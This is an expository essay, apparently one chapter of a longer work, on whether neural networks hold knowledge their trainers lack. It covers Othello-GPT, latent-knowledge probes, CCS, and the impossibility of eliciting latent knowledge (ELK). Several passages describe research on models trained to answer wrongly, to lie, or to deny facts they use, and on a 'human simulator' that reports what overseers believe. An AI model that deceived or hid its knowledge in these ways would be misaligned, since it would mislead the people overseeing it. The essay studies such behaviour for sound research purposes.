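The untrained network is an important control because a flexible probe might work out the board itself from traces of the moves. The same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network, so training must be the main reason the board can be read accurately from the trained one.

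Memorised games can't explain the result either. Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate on test games was still only 0.02%. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table is therefore an implausible explanation, since it would have no entries for the missing games.

The linear probes failed because they were looking for the wrong quantity. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work well if they look for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Suppose we write +1 for black, for a disc that belongs to the player about to move, and for black's turn, and −1 for the opposites. Then

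colour = owner × turn.

Colour is the product of owner and turn, as in the planted rule y = x1·x2, so no linear probe can compute it from those two. Researchers who had tried only linear probes for colour might have concluded that the network did not represent the board. This mistake is easier to make when nobody knows which concepts a network uses.

To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues altered its internal values until the probe's reading of one square changed, then compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where the altered position could never arise in a legal game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network couldn't have learned the right moves for those positions from any game, so it must have computed them from the altered board.

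Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy. As with addition, the trainers already knew the rules and could work out any position. These experiments show that a network can work out a fact that isn't in its inputs, but they don't show that it knew anything about Othello that its trainers didn't.

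### One board or many local rules?

A network might represent most of the board correctly without using that representation as a single picture of the game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of "world model". In the weak sense, someone can read the state of the world from the model's internal values. The strong sense also requires the model to keep one consistent picture of the world, use it, and apply it to new situations.

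*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) concludes that Othello-GPT has an internal board but also relies on brittle rules of thumb. It may use these rules partly to maintain the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a network that first updates its board and then uses it to predict moves. A large enough set of local rules could do the updating.

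In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on Othello uses the state of the board when it learns a new task. They labelled each possible board 0 or 1 at random and fine-tuned networks on a few examples. Many different move sequences lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should give all those sequences the same label. Out of a perfect score of 1, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. The trained transformer was worse than the untrained one at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84.

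When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often produced a board with some wrong squares but the right set of legal moves. The boards it confused tended to have the same legal moves. It seemed to have kept only as much of the board as it needed for its original task.

This fits Li and colleagues' results better than it may seem. Their best probe misreads 1.7% of squares, or about one per board, so it could often miss the full position. An intervention can also show that a network uses the board to choose moves, but not that it would use the board for anything else.

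The choice of training games also matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which a network trained on random games passed tests of coherence and one trained on championship games failed. It concludes that a model recovers the structure of the world only as far as its training data require. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so a network can imitate them without learning every rule. But if the set of championship games was also much smaller, as it was for Li and colleagues, the amount of data may explain some of the difference.

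### Predicting orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where planets would be, and Newton later explained their paths by a force. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

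They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and it did badly. To find out what law it was following, they fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and searched for formulas that fitted its predictions. The true law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them close to this one. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the right law every time.

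The test may be partly unfair to the transformer, because only the comparison model was given the masses directly. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun. The transformer could in principle infer the mass from how far the planet pulls the sun, but the positions in its inputs were rounded to steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the sun. Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 times that distance.

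Missing masses don't fully explain the transformer's failure, because three of the five formulas leave out distance, which it could easily have worked out from the positions. It seems to have learned to continue orbits without any general quantity that behaves like gravity. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a network recovered Newton's law of gravitation, but its designers had built his laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed.

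If we judge by predictions, the transformer knows better than most people where planets will be. On the stricter view, it doesn't know the law of gravitation, even though all its training data came from Newton's laws.

### Does the knowledge belong to the network or to its data?

If networks trained on the same data contain different rules, it is unclear which rules they learned from the data. In *Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data* (1999), Gorban, Mirkes and Tsaregorodtsev described a way to get readable rules from small networks. They trained a network, removed inputs, units and connections one at a time while retraining it, and simplified what was left until a person could put it into words. Networks that started with the same architecture often produced different rules.

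One of their networks predicted whether the party in power would win a US presidential election, using 12 yes-or-no questions and the elections from 1860 to 1980. After pruning, five questions and two hidden units were enough. Four questions survived in every run: whether the party had a serious contest in its primaries, whether there was major social tension, whether the economy had grown by more than 2.1% a year, and whether the president had made major political changes. The fifth question varied from run to run.

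The data seem to have settled the first four questions but not the fifth. The 31 elections can cover only a tiny part of the 4,096 possible sets of answers, so many rules fit them. The rules also correctly predicted all four later elections held by 1999, but coin flips would do that one time in 16.

It is therefore reasonable to attribute whatever appears in every run to the data, and the rest to the individual network. A fifth question that appears in only one network may still help predict elections, but that network's success on past elections is little evidence that it does, since the other networks did equally well with different questions. Gorban and colleagues did not see the disagreement as a defect. They let the sets of rules compete and suggested that a person could combine several into a better one.

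Networks that add modulo 113 can likewise use different frequencies and still agree on every sum. The sums come from the data, but the frequencies depend partly on chance, as the hidden values of a linear network can. All these networks know the same thing if knowledge means knowing the sums, but they may know different things if it includes the method, even though no test of their answers could tell them apart.

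### A network with 432 parameters that nobody can explain

Nanda and colleagues could recognise the trigonometry they found, but networks don't always use a method that people know. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, as a challenge to other researchers. Many of the networks take a short list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

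Under ARC's strict standard for understanding a network, an explanation must derive the network's accuracy from its weights, instead of measuring it on many examples. The explanation also can't rely on too many coincidences. ARC counts these in bits, roughly one for each yes-or-no fact about the weights that could have turned out otherwise. An explanation is complete if the total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

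ARC's explanation of a 10-parameter network that compares two numbers takes about 40 bits, which plausibly meets this standard. It predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC believes it also more or less understands a network with 32 parameters. It has not managed to fully explain the next network it studied closely, which has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time.

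ARC's researchers found part of the network's method. Five of its 16 hidden units roughly track the largest number so far, in some cases with one number left out. This helps because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the largest of those left. Most of the other 11 units have denser connections that the researchers could not work out. Using the same idea, they built a network by hand with 22 hidden units that is right 99% of the time.

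The network's 432 parameters would fit on one printed page, and anyone can do its task, which is to find the second largest of ten numbers. ARC's researchers know every answer and have a more accurate method of their own. They lack only the network's particular method, which is right 95.3% of the time.

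## Is a fact that can be read from inside a language model known by it?

A language model can contain a right answer and still write a wrong one, unlike the small networks in *AlgZoo*, which can show what they have computed only by outputting it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. The model gave a probability of 76% to "BMW", which makes an engine also called the B58, and in 1,000 attempts it never wrote "Volvo Buses". Yet a linear probe, trained to read from the model's internal values whether an answer is correct, ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

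### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For each question they list plausible answers, score each one, and pair every correct answer with every wrong one. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs),

and a model with K = 1 knows the fact fully. This avoids judging a model by a single answer, which may depend on chance or on how the model picks its words.

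K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities that the model gives to pieces of text, such as the probability of writing an answer, or of replying "True" when someone asks whether the answer is right. Internal scores can use anything the model computes along the way, which is what the probe does. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks the answers better than every external one. For the Volvo question, the scores were:

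| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

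By this definition, Gemma fully knows who makes the bus. But the probe's highest score is below 0.5, so anyone using it to classify answers as true or false would have rejected all six. Ranking answers correctly is a weaker requirement than marking one of them as true.

The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Across three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, largely because Llama was much better at checking answers than at producing them.

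For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the recorded answer to the list, and in 9% of questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, even though the model had never produced it. This is similar to how people can recognise a name they couldn't recall.

This kind of knowledge is hard to use. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the recorded answer to the samples raised it to 32.0%. But a trainer can add the right answer only if they already have it. Otherwise they would need to give the probe a long list of candidates, such as every known bus manufacturer, and the probe might not rank the right one first among so many.

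### Does the probe supply the answer?

Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that overlapped with the test, so the probe could not have memorised the test answers, such as who wrote a particular book. It could still have learned general signs of a correct answer. The recorded answers came from a database and the wrong ones from the model, so they might differ in style. One way to check would be to add wrong names that come from the same database and that the model had also never produced, then count how often the probe ranks one of them first.

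Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that when models wrote their own answers, a simple predictor using ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes on the models' internal values. To remove such clues, they designed a test in which the model could only say yes or no. They took 1,200 logical arguments, half of them with a small change that made the conclusion invalid, and asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each conclusion followed, and it said yes every time.

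A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 96% of pairs, even for kinds of argument absent from its training data. Ranking conclusions by how many words they shared with the premises gave the right order in 76% of pairs, so the probe's result is less impressive than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

The model's output probabilities also contained most of the information about whether a conclusion was valid. The model always preferred "yes" to "no", but in 89% of pairs its preference was stronger for the valid conclusion. Requiring a stronger preference before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe outperformed the output probabilities by less than one percentage point.

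A shifted threshold can't explain the result in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. But Villuri and colleagues show that a wrong answer doesn't mean the right one is hidden, since the right one may be readable from the output probabilities without a probe.

The second task shows that a probe can also recover almost nothing. An ant moves around a grid, and the model must classify a stated final position as right or wrong. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so a position alone did not reveal whether it was right. On long paths, the probe ranked 58% of pairs correctly and the output probabilities 54%, both close to guessing. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, the probe ranked 70% correctly and the output probabilities 59%.

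Another control is to test whether a probe on a different model predicts the first model's mistakes equally well. Researchers often train probes to predict, from a model's internal values for a question, whether the model will answer correctly. A successful probe might be reading something that only this model contains, or it might just be detecting that the question is easy. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on three models of similar size and found that a probe on one model could usually predict another model's mistakes about as well as a probe on that other model could.

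The models' answers matched in correctness on about 80% of factual questions, so Ashuach and colleagues also looked at only the questions where they differed. On those questions, a probe on the model's own values had an advantage of about 5% for facts but none for mathematics. This fits the idea that models remember different facts, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem can largely be judged from the problem itself.

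As with Othello-GPT, only an intervention could show that the model uses what the probe reads. In the Volvo example, whatever the probe read did not lead the model to write the right answer. Someone who thinks a belief must guide behaviour could therefore say that Gemma contained the answer without knowing it, or that it knew the answer only when asked to check it.

### Looking for truth without labels

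*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train a probe without labelled examples. It relies on the fact that the two answers to a clear yes-or-no question can't both be correct.

CCS writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's internal values for each version. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect which word is there. It then trains a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, with the loss

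(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises hedging. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, one that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that outputs 1 and 0 has a loss of 0. The loss doesn't depend on which answer is right.

Burns and colleagues tested five models on ten sets of questions. Average accuracy was 62.8% when they took the answer to which the model gave the higher probability. Adjusting the threshold so that the two answers came up equally often raised this to 67.2%. CCS, which is trained without labels, reached 71.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Swapping "true" and "false" leaves the CCS loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which is which. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored better on the test, which required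 the right answers, though they also described a way to choose without them.

They then tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS had found something more stable than the model's answers.

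In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) disputed that this was knowledge. They proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly. Suppose that half the questions end with the word "banana" and half with "shed". A probe could give 1 and 0 to the two versions of every "banana" question, and 0 and 1 to the two versions of every "shed" question. The probabilities in each pair add up to 1 and are as confident as possible, so the loss is zero, but the probe has learned nothing about the right answers.

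The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. The "banana" probe has to detect whether the word that ends the question goes with the answer that follows. This is the XOR problem again, so a linear probe can solve it only if the model's internal values already contain the combination of the two.

Experiments showed that this can happen. Farquhar and colleagues added "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews and used CCS to train probes to judge whether each review was positive. On a model with 70 billion parameters, many of the probes detected the added word perfectly, while their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the prompt instead included the randomly chosen opinion of a character called Alice, the probes' outputs tended to match her opinion. In a third experiment, Alice gave wrong answers only about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost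 half of the probes matched her wrong answers about companies but were right about other topics.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the second kind of probe may just be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, rather than an opinion. But they expect the problem to get worse with more capable models, which need to represent what many different people believe in order to predict what those people write. Each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so a consistency test could select the diamond vault example's human simulator, which reports what a person would think.

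They also found that CCS mostly agreed with a standard statistical method that looks for the largest differences in the data and ignores consistency. So CCS's successes may have come mainly from comparing the two versions of each question. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, and that CCS relies on the unstated assumption that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

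Later methods have the same problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a language model had to choose the better of two poems, when "better" secretly meant that the poem mentioned the sun. The paper's method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected the quality of a poem with the sun. The prompting and probing methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) did worse when the questions had a prominent feature unrelated to truth. Combining several predictors helped with some of these features but did not solve the problem.

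### Models trained to answer wrongly

If researchers train a model to give wrong answers in certain situations, they can check whether the right answers are still readable inside it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models in this way. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false.

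Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts containing the name "Alice", where the right answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to read either. The two answers differ when the prompt contains "Bob" instead. On those prompts, probes on the middle layers usually matched the right answer, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's answer.

They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

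(probe's score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers with Alice, and the floor is the score of one trained on Bob's answers with Bob. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best method scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap.

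The models seem to have kept track of the truth even when they didn't need it to imitate Bob. In the addition task, a model might work out the right answer only because it helps produce Bob's wrong one: knowing that the sum is 68 helps it predict that Bob would accept 78. But another task asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob only checks whether the second contains a word like "not" or "never", so a model can imitate him without working out the right answer. On the hard questions, the best method recovered 86% of the gap in this task and 81% in addition.

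The experiment also tested CCS, which recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. CCS needs no labels, so the extra questions should have helped. Mallen and colleagues also tried probes with random weights as a control. Some did fairly well once their direction was chosen to fit Alice's answers, so a probe's score should be compared with more than chance.

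These results may overstate how well probes work, because most of the models had learned Bob's rule through a small adjustment that left their original parameters in place. When Mallen and colleagues adjusted all the parameters, the best method recovered 69% of the gap on hard questions instead of 76%. A model that had learned its errors throughout training might represent the truth in a form that is harder to read, or not represent it at all.

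Later tests of probes on dishonest models have had mixed results. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes work in which probes were trained on lies told under instruction. These probes also detected lies in a model that deceived without instruction, but they failed on another model whose final answer diverged from its reasoning. The paper also cites a finding that changing only the writing style can reduce the accuracy of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance.

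Researchers may not always need a probe to find a fact that a model hides when asked directly. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The most effective way to get the models to state these facts was to write the first few words of an answer and let the model continue.

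### What a model's words leave out

Two studies from 2026 compare what a model says with other evidence from its output, without using probes. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model only on classical Chinese texts, then measured its perplexity on descriptions of real and invented historical events. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between at each step, so it is higher for text the model predicts less well. It averaged 31 for 92 real events, 75 for 92 invented ones, and 133 for real events with an invented detail added, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying.

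The model's wording did not show this difference. It used expressions of doubt in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions but only 3.5% of those to unfamiliar ones. Officials in classical texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a confident answer, and the model seems to have copied the habit. Chen and colleagues found a similar difference in perplexity in six of eight models, across three languages, but none of the eight expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions.

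High perplexity is poor evidence that a model takes something to be false. Ordinary classical Chinese prompts had an average perplexity of 229, far higher than that of the invented events, so no single cut-off would separate truth from fiction. Even among the historical events, the spread of values implies that an invented event would have higher perplexity than a real one in only about three pairs out of four. Perplexity is also calculated from the probabilities of text, so Gekhman and colleagues would call it an external score. The study shows that a model's probabilities can contain information that its wording doesn't, but not that the information is hidden inside the model.

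In the second study, the missing information was about the model's own choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked language models to choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety and two other qualities. As Goldberg had done with the psychologists, they fitted a regression to each model's choices. The regressions predicted 80.4% of new choices. But when the models named the quality that had mattered most, their answers matched the regression only 61.0% of the time.

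Some of these disagreements were close calls, in which two qualities mattered almost equally. To test which account was better in the rest, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases of disagreement and removed one quality from the description. Removing the quality that the regression had identified changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the quality that the model had named. The regression therefore identified what drove the choices more accurately than the models' own explanations did. Freedman and Toni conclude only that the models have a weak form of belief, limited to decisions like these, which they note falls short of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

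### Who holds the answers?

To score a probe, researchers need to know the right answers. Gekhman and colleagues had a database that listed the maker of the Volvo B58, and Mallen and colleagues wrote both the correct answers and Bob's mistakes. Mallen and colleagues explain that they could not use questions too hard for human experts, because they would have had no answers to check the probes against. These studies therefore show that a model can contain knowledge it doesn't express, but not that it contains knowledge its trainers lack.

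Some experiments come closer than others to showing that a model knows something its trainers do not. When a probe is trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, its trainers could in principle not know the hard answers, since the experimenters use them only to check the result. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* goes further by testing whether a model can tell a blogger's gender from their writing, a task at which language models are much better than people. The experimenters could still check the model's answers because the bloggers' genders were on record.

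Nobody had told Freedman and Toni which qualities influenced a model's choices, so they had to work that out from the choices. They learned a fact about the model that the model itself reported poorly, but they learned nothing new about drugs.

A trainer who wants to learn something new about the world would have to train a probe on questions with known answers, then trust it on a question whose answer is unknown. If the probe instead reported the opinion of someone like Alice, its answers could still look confident and consistent. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* warns that such failures "could happen silently" when there are no correct answers to compare against.

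## How can knowledge that nobody had be confirmed?

Researchers scored the probes against recorded answers, but no recorded answer exists for something nobody knows, so they need another way to check a model's claim about it.

In the 1840s, astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet existed, and they calculated where it should be. The planet, Neptune, was too faint to see with the naked eye, but in September 1846 Johann Galle confirmed the prediction by finding it with a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses Neptune as an example of a latent variable, something people can infer but not yet observe.

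People can confirm a model's discovery by observation, by trying to learn it from the model, or by having a computer check a proof. All of these take work, and training a model to be honest and then asking it would be easier.

### Why correct feedback is not enough

Friedl and colleagues proved that training a model on questions people can answer can't guarantee that it will honestly answer questions they can't, even if they never reward a wrong answer. If the model did report what it believed on those questions, this would solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

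They call an answer honest if the model considers it at least as probable as any other, given what it has observed. An honest answer can still be false, as when a football referee makes a wrong call by relying on a linesman who is right 99% of the time. But if a model has enough ability and information to work out the truth, its honest answers are the true ones, so rewarding truth looks like a sensible way to get honesty.

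In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's verdicts to say whether pieces of code are correct. The engineer judges every training example correctly but would miss some very subtle bugs. Let Y be the right verdict, E the engineer's verdict and D the model's answer. Slightly simplified, the proof compares two goals:

U = 1 if D = Y, and 0 otherwise

V = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise.

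During training E always equals Y, so the two goals give every answer the same score. A model that pursues V everywhere, as the human simulator does in the diamond vault, gets a perfect score in training but calls code correct when the code has a bug that the engineer would miss. If the training method could produce any model with a perfect score, it could produce this one. More examples of the same kind don't help, because the two goals agree on all of them.

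The result is worse if the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, because every model with the best possible score then gives the engineer's answers instead of its own.

The proof assumes that the model and its trainers have the same list of variables and the same words for them, so it doesn't cover models with concepts that people lack. It also assumes that the model never misreads its inputs, and it covers only questions about the value of a variable. Honesty would probably be harder to get without these simplifications.

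A more debatable assumption is that the training method is indifferent between models with perfect scores. Friedl and colleagues count a method as indifferent between two models if, for all its developers know, it could produce either. Most of the theorem follows from this assumption, since a method that might produce any model with perfect scores might produce a dishonest one. Real methods do favour some models, as when a penalty on large weights favours some linear networks over others that make identical predictions. Training might also favour honest models, or dishonest ones, and the theorem gives no probability for either. Learning more about what training favours could therefore mean that the theorem no longer applies to a method.

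The theorem also covers only feedback on a model's behaviour. It leaves open whether trainers could get an honest model by also using its internal values, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. And people can still check an individual answer after the model gives it.

### Teaching new ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any person. Its moves show its strength but not the ideas behind them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched inside the program for ideas that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

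They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. An idea that explains such a disagreement is probably one that the program learned late. Before it moves, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations of the game. For each position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and some worse ones, and recorded the network's internal values z after each move. They then looked for a list of weights v with

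v·z⁺ > v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from a worse one. If the plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Of all the lists that work, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. Each v is a candidate concept.

Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. First, they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

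The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct v more accurately from the network's internal values for AlphaZero's games than from those for the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

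The novelty filter is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it measures what grandmasters play, not what they know. An idea that every grandmaster knows but rarely gets to use could pass it.

Each grandmaster then tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

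| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error of 0.12, but these counts and the average imply at least 0.32, because each score could only change by a whole number of puzzles. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors, which is still more than luck would usually produce, but much less than the paper's standard error would give.

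The larger problem is the lack of a control group. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a grandmaster may simply look harder for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players of this strength already look for such moves. Their student networks did have a control. Each grandmaster could have solved puzzles on six concepts, studied only three of them, and then tried new puzzles on all six. A gain limited to the three studied concepts would show that the grandmaster had learned those ideas. Michie's third grade of machine learning also requires a comparison with people who studied without the machine's help.

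The grandmasters' comments suggest what they may have learned. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, and in one continuation this let White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but combining it with a long-term queen sacrifice surprised the grandmaster. He solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

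*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also reports a lesson that failed. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before being taught but missed the corresponding move afterwards, rejecting a pawn advance because it seemed to let Black stay a pawn ahead. In the second test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The scores may therefore understate what they had noticed, though a player who rejects a good idea has not fully learned it.

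In the earlier version, the researchers also strengthened AlphaZero's internal values for strategic themes that people had already named, and it solved more puzzles on those themes. This shows that their method can find concepts the program uses, but they did not run this test on the new concepts.

### A cue in the retina

Medical records can confirm a discovery even if nobody understands it. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. Given photographs from a randomly chosen man and woman, the network could tell which was which 97% of the time in each of two separate groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. In the larger group, its age predictions were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always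 guessing the mean age.

The trainers already had each patient's sex on record, but they learned from the network that a photograph of the retina reveals it, which eye doctors had not known. According to the Centre for Brain Health, both eye doctors and people with no training were right about 50% of the time when they tried to tell men's retinas from women's.

A high score on held-out photographs doesn't rule out a shortcut like the one in the Covid X-rays. The two test groups came from the same two sources as the training data, so a difference in how clinics photographed men and women could have helped the model on both. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained their own model in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* and tested it on photographs from elsewhere. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Part of its success may have depended on the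 original collection, but most of it carried over to the new photographs.

It was harder to find out which features the networks used. Poplin and colleagues mapped the regions that mattered most for each prediction, and the maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. However, they made the maps with smaller, less accurate networks, which may not have used the same features as the ones that reached 97%. The maps also don't identify which features within a region mattered.

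Ordinary measurements of the eye partly reveal a person's sex. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a regression that predicts sex from features people chose, such as the colour around the optic disc, the disc's shape and the paths of blood vessels. Given a man and a woman, both young adults, the regression ranked them correctly about 78% of the time. Women's discs, for example, tended to be more oval.

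The Centre for Brain Health describes a study in which researchers examined a network's decisions and drew 14 hypotheses from them about how men's and women's retinas differ. Nine gave significant results, and five of those held up when the researchers checked them again. If they used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would have produced fewer than one significant result on average. Men's retinas had more blood vessels and a darker ring around the optic disc, among other differences. The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts, and both groups got better at telling men's retinas from women's.

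This is stronger evidence of teaching than the chess study, because the answers came from patients' records rather than the model, and people initially did no better than chance. But the features people learned may not be the only ones the networks use. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a 2026 paper, still describes the features behind these predictions as elusive.

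### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

In the retinal studies, researchers could test their explanations on many photographs. An explanation is much harder to confirm when there are few patients. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes such a case from 2026. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, examined Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA. Its developers had used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose DNA fragments in blood. They trained the detector on samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

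Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, chemical marks on DNA, and Goodfire expected the detector to rely on these marks. Probes could recover both methylation and the length of each DNA fragment from the model's last layer. To find out which mattered, the researchers split the layer's internal values into many features and estimated how much each contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the detector's performance, and all nine closely followed fragment length.

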